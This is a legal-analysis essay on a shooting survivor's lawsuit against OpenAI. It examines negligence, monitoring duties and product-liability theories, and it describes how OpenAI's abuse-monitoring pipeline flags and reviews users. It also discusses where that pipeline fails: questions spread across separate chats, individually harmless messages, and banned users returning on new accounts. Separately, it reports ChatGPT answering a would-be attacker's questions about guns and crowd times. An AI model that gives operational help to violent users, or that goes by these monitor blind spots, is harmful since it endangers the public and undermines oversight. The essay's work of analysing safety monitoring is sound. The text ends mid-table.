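On 14 December 1987, Thomas Knapp bought a rifle at a K-Mart store in Florida. By his own account, he had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer since that morning. His handwriting was so bad that the clerk filled in the federal form for him and had him initial the answers. Knapp then followed a car carrying his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, rammed it off the road and shot her. She survived but was left quadriplegic. A jury found K-Mart negligent, but an appeal court threw out the judgment. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation*, Justice Anstead (1997) held for a unanimous Florida Supreme Court that the law allowed her claim.

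He relied on section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The section covers anyone who supplies a "chattel", or movable property, to someone the supplier knows or has reason to know is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. It applies to sellers, lenders and donors, and is the basis of Mall's negligent entrustment count.

| | K-Mart | OpenAI, on the plaintiffs' account |
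|---|---|---|
| What the company supplied | A rifle and bullets | Continued access to ChatGPT |
| Who dealt with the customer | A clerk, face to face | Software |
| Signs of danger | Heavy drinking, illegible handwriting | Suicidal remarks, and questions about school shootings, guns and a busy campus building |
| Part in the injury | Knapp shot Kitchen with the rifle | Ikner used guns he got from his stepmother, after asking ChatGPT about them |

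This comparison favours Gourley only on the signs of danger. Knapp was visibly drunk, but nothing in the opinion suggests that he told the clerk anything about Kitchen. Ikner revealed far more about what was on his mind.

The other differences all help OpenAI. An online account is not obviously a chattel. Florida courts class guns as dangerous instrumentalities, which call for the "highest degree of care", and putting a chatbot in that class would be a large step. Anstead also distinguished a Michigan case in which a customer had picked up ammunition from a self-service shelf and the court held that the shop could not have foreseen the shooting that followed. In *Kitchen*, a clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is like the self-service shelf, since no employee was watching. Gourley can argue that it is more like the clerk, since it took in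 each request and responded to it. Both comparisons are fair, but Anstead's reasoning depended on a person who had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

Entrustment would become a strong claim if OpenAI had marked Ikner's account as dangerous before the attack and left it open. One of the suits filed by families over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleges that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Gold reported that Altman apologised to the town that April because OpenAI had not alerted the authorities after its staff flagged the account. OpenAI says it identified Ikner's account only after the Florida State shooting. Unless discovery turns up an earlier flag, Gourley has to argue that unread messages on OpenAI's servers gave the company "reason to know", and no case that Anstead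 discussed goes that far.

### Having chosen to monitor, did OpenAI have to do it well?

Before dawn on 4 September 1997, a truck struck and killed 14-year-old Dante Johnson as he walked to his school bus stop in Jacksonville. The nearest streetlight was out. Clay Electric had a contract to maintain the lights but had never set up regular night inspections. The trial court found that the driver would have seen Dante in time if the lights had been working. Justice Shaw held in *Clay Elec. Co-Op., Inc. v. Johnson* (2003) that the company owed Dante a duty of care even though it had no contract with him. Under the "undertaker's doctrine", anyone who takes on a service has to perform it carefully.

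Mall's negligent undertaking count applies this doctrine to OpenAI's monitoring of its users. The theory avoids the general rule more neatly than anything else Gourley could plead, because it treats a failure to act as a badly performed act. Mall cites OpenAI's statement that when users are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team, which can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. She adds that this work was meant to protect members of the public, among others.

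The doctrine's conditions are hard to meet here, though. Someone who undertakes a service is liable to an outsider only if his carelessness increased the risk of harm, if he had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the harm occurred because somebody relied on him. FSU may have owed its students protection, but it never delegated that duty to OpenAI. The argument from reliance is almost as weak. Dante's grandmother might have driven him to the bus stop if she had known the light was out, but it is hard to think of a precaution that Gourley, the university or the police gave up because they trusted OpenAI to watch its users.

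The remaining argument is that OpenAI increased the risk. OpenAI can argue that poor monitoring left Gourley no worse off than no monitoring would have. Clay Electric made the same argument about its streetlight and lost, but only because the street had been lit until the company neglected the light. Gourley similarly needs to identify a protection that worked until OpenAI let it lapse.

Mall alleges that ChatGPT refused to discuss certain dangerous content from 2022 to early 2024, and that OpenAI began to soften those refusals on 8 May 2024, when it published the Model Spec, which governs the chatbot's behaviour. If the earlier version would have refused Ikner's questions, OpenAI in effect removed a working safeguard, like a utility switching off a working light. Nobody has shown that the earlier version would have refused them. OpenAI could also reply that it changed its policy deliberately,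 which is different from failing to maintain a safeguard it still claimed to provide. Shaw denied that his ruling would force utilities to keep a service going for ever.

The scope of the undertaking could also be a problem for Mall. In *Felsen v. Fla Power & Light*, the power company had agreed to maintain a light over an alley in Miami Beach. The city later built a car park beside the alley and installed its own lights, and the appeal court held that the company had not undertaken a duty to the plaintiff. OpenAI can similarly argue that it undertook only to review users whom its systems had detected planning violence, not to find every such user. Mall also counts ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations as an undertaking, but this is less convincing because, by her own account, OpenAI offered the feature to personalise the service.

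Gourley also cannot rely simply on proof that OpenAI broke its own rules. K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to drunk customers, and the trial judge told the jury that a breach of it was evidence of negligence. The appeal court held that this instruction was wrong, and the Supreme Court left that part of the decision in place.

She needs evidence of what OpenAI was doing in April 2025, because the description of its review team that Mall quotes comes from an August 2025 statement, the same one that contains the admission about long conversations. She also needs evidence that OpenAI did it worse than before, or in a way that made an attack more likely. If she can get both, this is her second-best argument.

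### Warning the police or the university

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a psychologist that he intended to. Her parents sued the University of California, which employed the psychologist. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. Many states followed California, but plaintiffs have seldom won. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases and only six verdicts for plaintiffs.

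A divided Florida appeal court refused to impose a duty to warn on psychiatrists. In 1986 Lawrence Blaylock, an outpatient of the psychiatrist Milton Burglass, shot and killed Wayne Boynton Jr. Boynton's parents alleged that Burglass should have warned their son, the family or the police. Judge Jorgenson, writing for the majority, rejected the claim because a psychiatrist cannot control a voluntary outpatient, nobody can reliably predict violence, and patients will not speak freely to a doctor who may report them. Chief Judge Schwartz dissented. He wrote that Blaylock had threatened during a consultation to kill Boynton, and that even a phone call might have saved Boynton. He considered the point about control irrelevant because the parents blamed Burglass for failing to warn anyone, not for what his patient did.

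Other Florida appeal courts sided with the majority. In the 1997 case *Green v. Ross*, the court said the choice between Jorgenson and Schwartz came down to "judicial philosophy" and chose Jorgenson. Gross cites a 2012 decision to the same effect from the appeal court whose district includes Tallahassee. These rulings bind a federal judge less firmly than Florida Supreme Court rulings do, but he will normally follow them unless he has good reason to think the higher court would disagree.

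Florida's legislature has gone a little further than its judges. A 1988 law allowed psychiatrists to disclose a patient's threat but did not require it. After the Parkland shooting, the legislature amended *Communications confidential; exceptions* (2019) to require psychiatrists to report certain threats to the police. The requirement applies when a patient has made a specific threat to kill or seriously injure an identified or readily available person, and the psychiatrist judges that the patient is able to carry it out and intends to do so imminently. Warning the victim is still optional. Judge Gerber, who agreed with the result in the Parkland case, noted that the new law does not make a psychiatrist who stays silent liable to the victims.

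A duty to warn is Gourley's weakest argument. On the published evidence, Ikner never announced an attack, so even a psychiatrist who had received all his messages would probably have had no duty to report him. Gourley would be asking the court to impose a stricter duty on a software company than the legislature imposes on doctors. OpenAI also could not have identified her as a likely victim among FSU's students, so it could have helped only by calling the police or the university.

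Some of Jorgenson's reasons do not apply to a chatbot. OpenAI now tells users that it may refer violent threats to the police, so it would struggle to argue that any disclosure would destroy their trust. It can also close an account at will, while a doctor has no similar control over a patient. But violence is at least as hard to predict for a company that sees only text, and the difficulty of prediction was the reason Jorgenson returned to in his conclusion.

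(Mall's separate counts for failure to warn are mainly about warning users and the public of ChatGPT's own risks, which is a matter of product law.)

### What OpenAI could have known

In a motion against one woman's suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Curley (2026) reported the motion on 28 September, a month after Gourley sued. In October, OpenAI argued in three of the FSU suits that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360. In November, it argued that the amended claims have no basis in established law, Mathur-Ashton reported.

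The plaintiffs argue in their complaints that OpenAI did not need to be told. Joshi's *Complaint* alleges that the system should have alerted a person to a specific plan for imminent harm. Mall argues for a broader duty to design, test and monitor ChatGPT so that it does not help users hurt other people. OpenAI can answer Joshi that there was no stated plan to detect. Mall's argument is closer to *McCain* because it depends on a danger that OpenAI could foresee before Ikner typed anything.

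Gourley would do well to argue it Mall's way. OpenAI can cite *Boynton*, the Parkland decision and thirty years of consistent rulings against a claim that it should have reported Ikner. It has no Florida decision directly on point against a claim that it carelessly built a chatbot that would answer those questions from that user, and Gourley can cite *McCain*, which comes from the state's highest court. The judge could easily dismiss any claim that rests on a duty to warn and let the careless design claim go on to discovery. He could also reject both, since federal judges are wary of extending a state's injury law to questions its own courts have not decided.

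## Could OpenAI's monitoring have caught the conversations?

Gourley's complaint that ChatGPT failed to connect the dots treats the chatbot and OpenAI's monitoring as one thing. OpenAI bans users and calls the police through a system of software and staff that checks conversations for misuse. That system is separate from the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers, and either can fail without the other. ChatGPT may refuse a dangerous request that nobody at the company hears about, or answer one that the monitoring software has flagged.

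### How a message can lead to a call to the police

The fullest description of the monitoring system is in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April of that year. A case can go through five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Much of this work falls to classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible threat" and "harmless". OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known prohibited files.
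2. If the software finds something worrying, it flags the conversation or the whole account.
3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review or find that the user broke OpenAI's rules.
4. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones. He can appeal.
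5. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

OpenAI's reviewers see a conversation only if the software flags it or someone reports it. Few of the cases they see reach the police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, puts the usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year.

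OpenAI reports far more often when the subject is child abuse. It made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but no comparable federal law covers users who seem violent. Hash-matching, which is good at recognising known images of abuse, cannot detect a user's intentions.

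### What was running in April 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the August statement that Mall quotes about the review team, describes the system in the present tense and does not give a start date.

A Canadian case provides better evidence about April. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company's software had detected a violent user's account in June 2025. Reviewers then considered both a ban and a police referral. Every stage of the process therefore existed within about two months of the FSU shooting. OpenAI is unlikely to have built it all in that time, so some version was probably running while Ikner was using ChatGPT, though the Canadian case doesn't establish how well that version worked.

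OpenAI's test for calling the police was probably stricter in early 2025. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers had presumably expected to find most of these in a conversation. Ikner's messages touched on all three, with questions about a building, guns and the hours when the building was full. But he asked about them separately, so a reviewer would have had to treat the questions as parts of one plan.

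His suicidal remarks were his most explicit warning, but they probably would not have led to a police referral either. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the same rule applied in April, the most he could have expected was encouragement to seek help.

OpenAI also admitted in August that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT gave answers that the company meant to block. This admission is of limited help to Gourley because OpenAI was writing mainly about users in distress and did not say how often its software misjudged a danger to other people.

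### What ChatGPT's memory could link

Mall alleges that from about 2024 a memory feature let ChatGPT "reference past conversations". Uthmeier's civil *Complaint* against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, makes the same allegation in almost the same words. Both overstate what the feature could do for most of the time Ikner used ChatGPT. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a page the company has updated several times.

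| Date | What changed | Which accounts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI began testing saved memories, which are notes that ChatGPT carries into later chats | A small share of free and Plus users |
| September 2024 | OpenAI made saved memories widely available | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT began to draw on all past conversations as well | Plus and Pro |
| 3 June 2025 | OpenAI began to roll out a lighter version that uses recent conversations | Free |

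The older version usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares it to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The April 2025 version gathered information from old chats in the background, without a request.

The published accounts do not make clear which ChatGPT plan Ikner had. On the morning of the attack, ChatGPT still worked from saved notes for free users, while the newer version had been available to Plus and Pro subscribers for a week. ChatGPT's remark about his recent conversion to Christianity does not show which version he was using, because either could have stored that fact.

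OpenAI designed both versions to personalise answers, not to detect danger. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. ChatGPT may therefore have left out Ikner's depression while saving less sensitive details, such as his taste in haircuts.

Memory matters only between chats, though. Within a single chat, ChatGPT normally works from the earlier messages, so it matters whether Ikner asked all his questions on the last morning in one chat. The accounts do not make this clear, but the prosecutors' exhibits should. If he asked them in one chat, ChatGPT gave him the student union's busy hours when his question about a shooting at FSU was already in the conversation, and OpenAI cannot blame limited memory.

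If the accused shooter opened a new chat for each topic, ChatGPT may not have been able to recall the earlier ones, which gives OpenAI a better excuse for its answers. That excuse doesn't extend to the monitoring system. Prosecutors have more than 13,000 messages from the account, so the messages were still stored after each chat ended, and OpenAI could in principle have used software to analyze them together.

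### Thirteen months of messages and one morning

Software that scores messages one at a time has a fair chance of catching an explicit threat, and a reviewer can understand one in seconds. The same software will miss a pattern of individually harmless questions. To find the pattern, software has to keep track of earlier messages, identify which still matter, and add up several weak signs.

Looking further back also produces more false alarms. Over a year, many students will ask about Columbine for a class, mention feeling low and upload a picture of a gun, but far fewer will do all three in a day. However, a system that checks only the last day can miss someone who prepares slowly.

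Ikner's most alarming messages came within a few hours, so the pattern was easier to detect than the size of the record suggests. Software could have found it without analysing any messages from before 17 April.

As the evidence grew, there was less time to act on it. The user asked about operating the guns and the union's busiest hours only after the 9:27 exchanges about publicity. In the remaining two and a half hours, the software would have had to flag the account, a reviewer would have had to read it and pass it on, and an investigator would have had to identify the user and reach the right police force. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, a German report on the August 2025 announcement, asked whether that would be the force near the user or the one near OpenAI.

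If OpenAI had flagged the conversations in March, there would have been weeks to act, but the evidence would have been much weaker. Questions about past school shootings do not normally justify a ban, let alone a visit from the police. Gourley's lawyers would therefore do better to look for an exchange from the days before the attack than to rely on the number of messages. One of the undated gun photographs might be from those days.

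### Fifty attackers among 500 million users

Detecting attackers is also difficult because almost none of OpenAI's users are planning an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that ChatGPT has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning one. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 500,000 people who aren't planning an attack, along with about 50 who are.

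This would be a remarkably accurate classifier, but harmless users outnumber attackers by ten million to one. It would flag about 50 real attackers and 0.1 per cent of the 499,999,950 harmless users, which is about 500,000 people. A flagged user would therefore have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker.

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the whole batch would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 42 people working full time for a year. OpenAI would first need to narrow the pool with a second test, such as software that reads each flagged user's recent messages together. Suppose this software identifies 90 per cent of the attackers in the pool and clears 99 per cent of the harmless users.

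| Group | Planning an attack | Harmless | Chance that a given user is planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 499,999,950 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first test | About 50 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second | About 45 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 110 |

Reviewers could now get through the cases in about 830 hours, but the second test has cleared about five people who were planning an attack. It also can't catch anyone the first test missed. The calculation assumes that the two tests make different mistakes. If both flag the same violent vocabulary, a crime novelist who sets off the first will probably set off the second too.

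The 99 per cent figure is also far too high for users who never state a plan, as Ikner apparently never did. If the first test caught only half of them, nobody would look at 25 of the 50. OpenAI could make the test more sensitive, but if the test then wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless users, it would produce five million false flags.

This arithmetic is a good argument against calling the police about every flag, but a poor one against milder responses. Half a million harmless people would lose very little if a flag only made ChatGPT more careful about guns and crowds for the rest of the day. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* lists sixteen safeguards that she calls feasible, including inexpensive ones, such as intent classification, and a good deal of human review. Gourley should concentrate on the inexpensive ones. She would also need OpenAI's real error rates, which she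 could seek in discovery, because an invented example cannot establish what a reasonable system would have caught.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Canada, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to report them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Management decided not to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which also relays the Journal's reporting. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action.

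Police say Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, injured about 25 and took her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Six of the dead were children. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

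OpenAI said in O'Leary's letter that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". This is hard to reconcile with what the Florida Phoenix reported, that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT about plans for the attack. Perhaps the company saw violent scenarios that others read as plans because they knew what happened later.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed. Gourley says OpenAI should have suspended the gunman's access, and OpenAI could respond that a determined user may get back in after a ban. But a ban on the last morning would at least have interrupted him.

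Seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, the month of his apology to the town, as Gold reported.

The Canadian families' case differs from Gourley's in what OpenAI knew. The company's staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages and argued about them, but nobody has produced evidence that any employee saw Ikner's before the shooting. The families can therefore challenge a decision OpenAI made, while Gourley has to challenge its failure to notice Ikner's messages.

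Tumbler Ridge still helps Gourley somewhat, because it shows that within about two months of the FSU attack, OpenAI's software could pick out a user who talked about gun violence, and that its staff took the result seriously. But even if the software had flagged Ikner, OpenAI probably would not have called the police. It did not call them about the Tumbler Ridge account, which alarmed some of its own employees, and Ikner's account contained questions and no threat. To win on this point, Gourley would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have used a lower threshold for calling the police.

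### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI relaxed its criteria for police referrals "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026, so probably before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account it had banned in June 2025 today, it would refer it to police under the new criteria. She did not mention any attempt to recheck accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a check might have led OpenAI to Van Rootselaar in time.

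The new criteria fit Ikner's messages better than the old ones because they no longer require a user to spell out what he means to do. But they would have helped only if the software had flagged him first. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

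OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries", which come closest to what Gourley says was missing. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes them as short factual notes about worrying things a user has said, written by a model trained for safety work. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats only when there is a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then refuse a request that would look ordinary without the notes.

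OpenAI reported these results from its own tests, which used difficult simulated conversations:

| Test | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

The gain across several conversations is large, but OpenAI did not give the rates it started from. If the 52 per cent improvement is relative, it could mean a rise from 20 to about 30 safe responses in every hundred, or from 60 to about 91. The 16 per cent gain in single conversations is small, and it is more relevant if Ikner asked his last questions in one chat. The tests also measure how ChatGPT answers, not how often OpenAI's monitoring system alerts a reviewer.

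Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, Gourley may not use the new feature, a later improvement, to prove that OpenAI was negligent or that the earlier product was defective. She may use it to prove that the improvement was feasible, if OpenAI disputes that, but she would still have to show that OpenAI could have built it by April 2025, thirteen months before announcing it. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was still "researching ways" to make ChatGPT behave reliably across several conversations. OpenAI can cite this statement as evidence that the technology was not ready, but Gourley can also use it to argue that the company understood the gap and kept selling the product, though this statement too came after the shooting.

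### The privacy objection

Users were angry in August 2025 when they learned that OpenAI might report them to the police, according to Futurism. Six months later, after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had not alerted the police. heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers whose chats it had agreed not to use for training. OpenAI's legal team argued for users' privacy when staff wanted to report more cases, according to Inshorts. OpenAI has also argued that alerting the police more widely could do unintended harm, The Standard reported.

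The objection is serious because people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and violent fantasies they will never act on, and some are writing fiction. A mistaken report could send armed officers to the home of a frightened or suicidal person. If users came to expect this, some of those who most need help would stop telling ChatGPT about their problems, and it would have fewer chances to direct them to help.

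But the objection is much weaker when a trained employee reads a few messages under confidentiality rules, which OpenAI already allows. It barely applies to ChatGPT refusing to answer, because a refusal discloses nothing to the police or OpenAI's staff, and a student who only wanted a quiet hour for lunch could find the student union's busy times elsewhere.

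## Is ChatGPT a product, and was GPT-4o defective?

A strict liability claim would not require Gourley to prove that OpenAI owed a duty or was careless. But strict liability covers only products, and OpenAI denied in October 2026 that ChatGPT is one, Field (2026) reported. In California filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The article says this label would decide the case if a court accepted it. That is true of the strict liability claims, but a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly does not depend on the label in the same way.

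### Ideas and things

Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. They sued the book's American publisher, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against them. It held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. The judges also feared that authors would hold back useful information if they were liable for every error, however careful they had been.

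The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A pilot uses a chart as an instrument, as a hiker uses a compass, so a mistake on a chart is like a faulty compass needle. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

*Winter* does not bind a court applying Florida law, but its distinction is influential. The appeals court that rejected the Kentucky parents' suit in *James v. Meow Media* also refused to treat the ideas and images in video games as products. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software.

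The mushroom hunters complained that the book was wrong. Gourley's claim goes further in one respect, because most of the answers she objects to seem to have been accurate.

The survivor's best reply to the comparison with a book is that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse some requests, which a book cannot do. If that refusal system fails, the failure looks more like a defective part in a product than a bad idea in a book.

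### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest precedent is a lawsuit from Orlando brought by Megan Garcia, whose son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app's chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He exchanged romantic messages with chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging one of the chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out these facts as Garcia alleged them, because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case before anything was proved.

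The company argued that its app was a service. Judge Anne Conway disagreed on 21 May 2025. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", in the passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of any age check and of a way to report problems, according to Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Garcia also complained that the chatbots imitated people, down to stuttering and insisting that they were real. (Conway declined, separately, to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.)

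Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the order as a rejection of the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether the chatbot was a product remained open. Chambers is closer to the wording of the order, but Mondaq's caution about its weight is reasonable because Conway was ruling on allegations, the parties settled before she reached the merits, and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. She also sits in a different federal district, so the judge in Tallahassee can disagree with her. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope".

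Another part of the order may help Gourley keep some of the eleven OpenAI companies in her suit. Conway let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and took a substantial part in integrating it. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. On that reasoning, an OpenAI company that supplied the model could be liable even if another ran ChatGPT, but one that only handled share sales could not.

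Later rulings have not settled the question for ChatGPT. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, the National Law Review reported. On 13 April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let another suit continue, but he was deciding whether it duplicated a case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued. The suit for Adams resembles Gourley's because Adams, too, was a victim of someone else's conversations with ChatGPT.

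Social media cases suggest that Gourley could win on negligence without relying on product liability law. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. The court had declined to extend product liability law to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### Which of the alleged defects are defects in a product?

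In June 2026 the California judge upheld that verdict because there was evidence that Instagram's features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform" (quoted in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). This reasoning resembles Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it. That distinction is harder to apply to Gourley's suit. A teenager can become hooked on an app almost regardless of what it shows him, but an attacker who asks when a building is busy is helped only by the content of the answer.

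The table sorts the faults that Mall alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, most of which Gourley probably repeats.

| Alleged fault | Feature or content? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and validating replies | Feature, since training sets the tone | None of the quoted replies praises violence |
| Replies that end by inviting another question | Feature | Ikner had questions of his own anyway |
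| Answers about guns, crowds and news coverage | Content | Closest to the mushroom book |
| Failure to refuse in light of his earlier messages | Arguable | A judge could see it as either |
| Failure to alert a human reviewer | Feature of OpenAI's operations | Fits negligence better than product law |

Gourley should base her product claim on ChatGPT's failure to refuse. That failure covers the answers that could have been of practical use to Ikner, and focusing on it lets her object to a missing safeguard rather than to the information itself. OpenAI will reply that a refusal is only a decision about what to say, so a claim about refusals is really a claim about content. That argument is serious, but it would mean that a chatbot maker could never face a product claim for leaving out a safety mechanism, and Conway's order supports the opposite conclusion.

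### Florida's tests for a defect

Gourley did not need to be OpenAI's customer to bring a product claim. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court adopted strict liability and extended it to foreseeable bystanders. A road grader had reversed into a woman crossing a street under construction, and her husband blamed the lack of a reversing alarm and the driver's poor view behind him.

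However, the grader itself hit Mrs West, whereas Gourley was shot with a gun and a bullet that OpenAI did not make. *West* does not rule out Gourley's claim, but her claim would extend the case well beyond its facts.

Under Florida's main test, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. The leading case is *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), brought by a construction supervisor who developed cancer after working around materials that contained the company's asbestos. The Florida Supreme Court rejected an appeal court's requirement that he show a reasonable alternative design existed, although either side may still offer evidence about alternatives. Under the other test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Florida's standard jury instructions provide for both tests,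 and Mall pleads both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the outcome depends on how much of the conversation the jury considers. Anyone who asks ChatGPT when a student union is busiest expects an answer. Far fewer people would expect it to answer a user who had expressed suicidal thoughts that morning and asked about a shooting on the same campus. OpenAI will want the jury to consider each question separately, while Gourley will want it to consider the whole morning's conversation.

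The court in *Aubin* noted that manufacturers help create consumers' expectations through the image they give a product. Uthmeier's *Complaint* includes examples of OpenAI's marketing, but they are of limited use to Gourley. The campaigns about a farm and a tamale business, the boast of "Ph.D. level experts" and the post about planning dinner parties advertise ChatGPT's competence, not that it will refuse to help a criminal. The examples that Uthmeier dates also came out after the shooting. Gourley needs statements about safety that OpenAI made before April 2025.

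In weighing risk against benefit, the side whose definition of the design the judge accepts will have a strong advantage. OpenAI is better off if the design is a chatbot that answers factual questions, which are nearly always harmless. Defining it as a chatbot that ignores a sequence of warning signs helps Gourley, because almost nobody benefits from that.

Two rules about timing are hard to apply to ChatGPT. Mall makes the standard allegation that it was defective when it left OpenAI's control, but it never left, because OpenAI runs it on its own servers and changes it at will. This supports the company's claim that it offers a service, though it also prevents OpenAI from blaming anyone else for altering the product. A Florida statute also requires jurors to consider what was technically possible when a product was made, not when it injured someone. For GPT-4o, that could mean the launch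 in May 2024 or the last update before the attack eleven months later, and what was technically possible may have changed considerably in between.

### Would a warning have helped?

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Mall brings two such counts, one in strict liability and one in negligence. She says OpenAI should have disclosed that ChatGPT could validate delusions, assist violent users and miss warning signs that build up across conversations.

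It is unclear who was supposed to read this warning. Ikner probably would not have stopped using ChatGPT on learning that it might assist a violent user. Gourley wasn't a party to the conversations, and a general notice would not have given her a reason to avoid the Student Union that Thursday. Mall answers that warnings would have led to earlier detection and intervention, but she does not identify anyone who would have intervened. The theory works far better in a case like Garcia's, because a mother who reads that a chatbot encourages dependence can take it away from her son.

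Uthmeier's complaint that OpenAI's advertisements fail to mention ChatGPT's mistakes does not fill the gap. That is a warning about false answers.

### A week of testing in May 2024

Gourley's most vivid allegations concern the launch of GPT-4o. WTXL reports that she quotes OpenAI's safety team as saying that the testing was "squeezed", and also quotes the employee's remark about the launch party. Her lawyers did not unearth this material, as *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which dates from two months earlier, contains the same remark and the same reference to a "single week".

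Most of the quotations about safety in these suits come from a July 2024 *Washington Post* report; posts on X by Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until he resigned; an April 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Altman; and two statements OpenAI published in the spring of 2025. These sources do not all concern the same event.

| Words quoted | Used by | First source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
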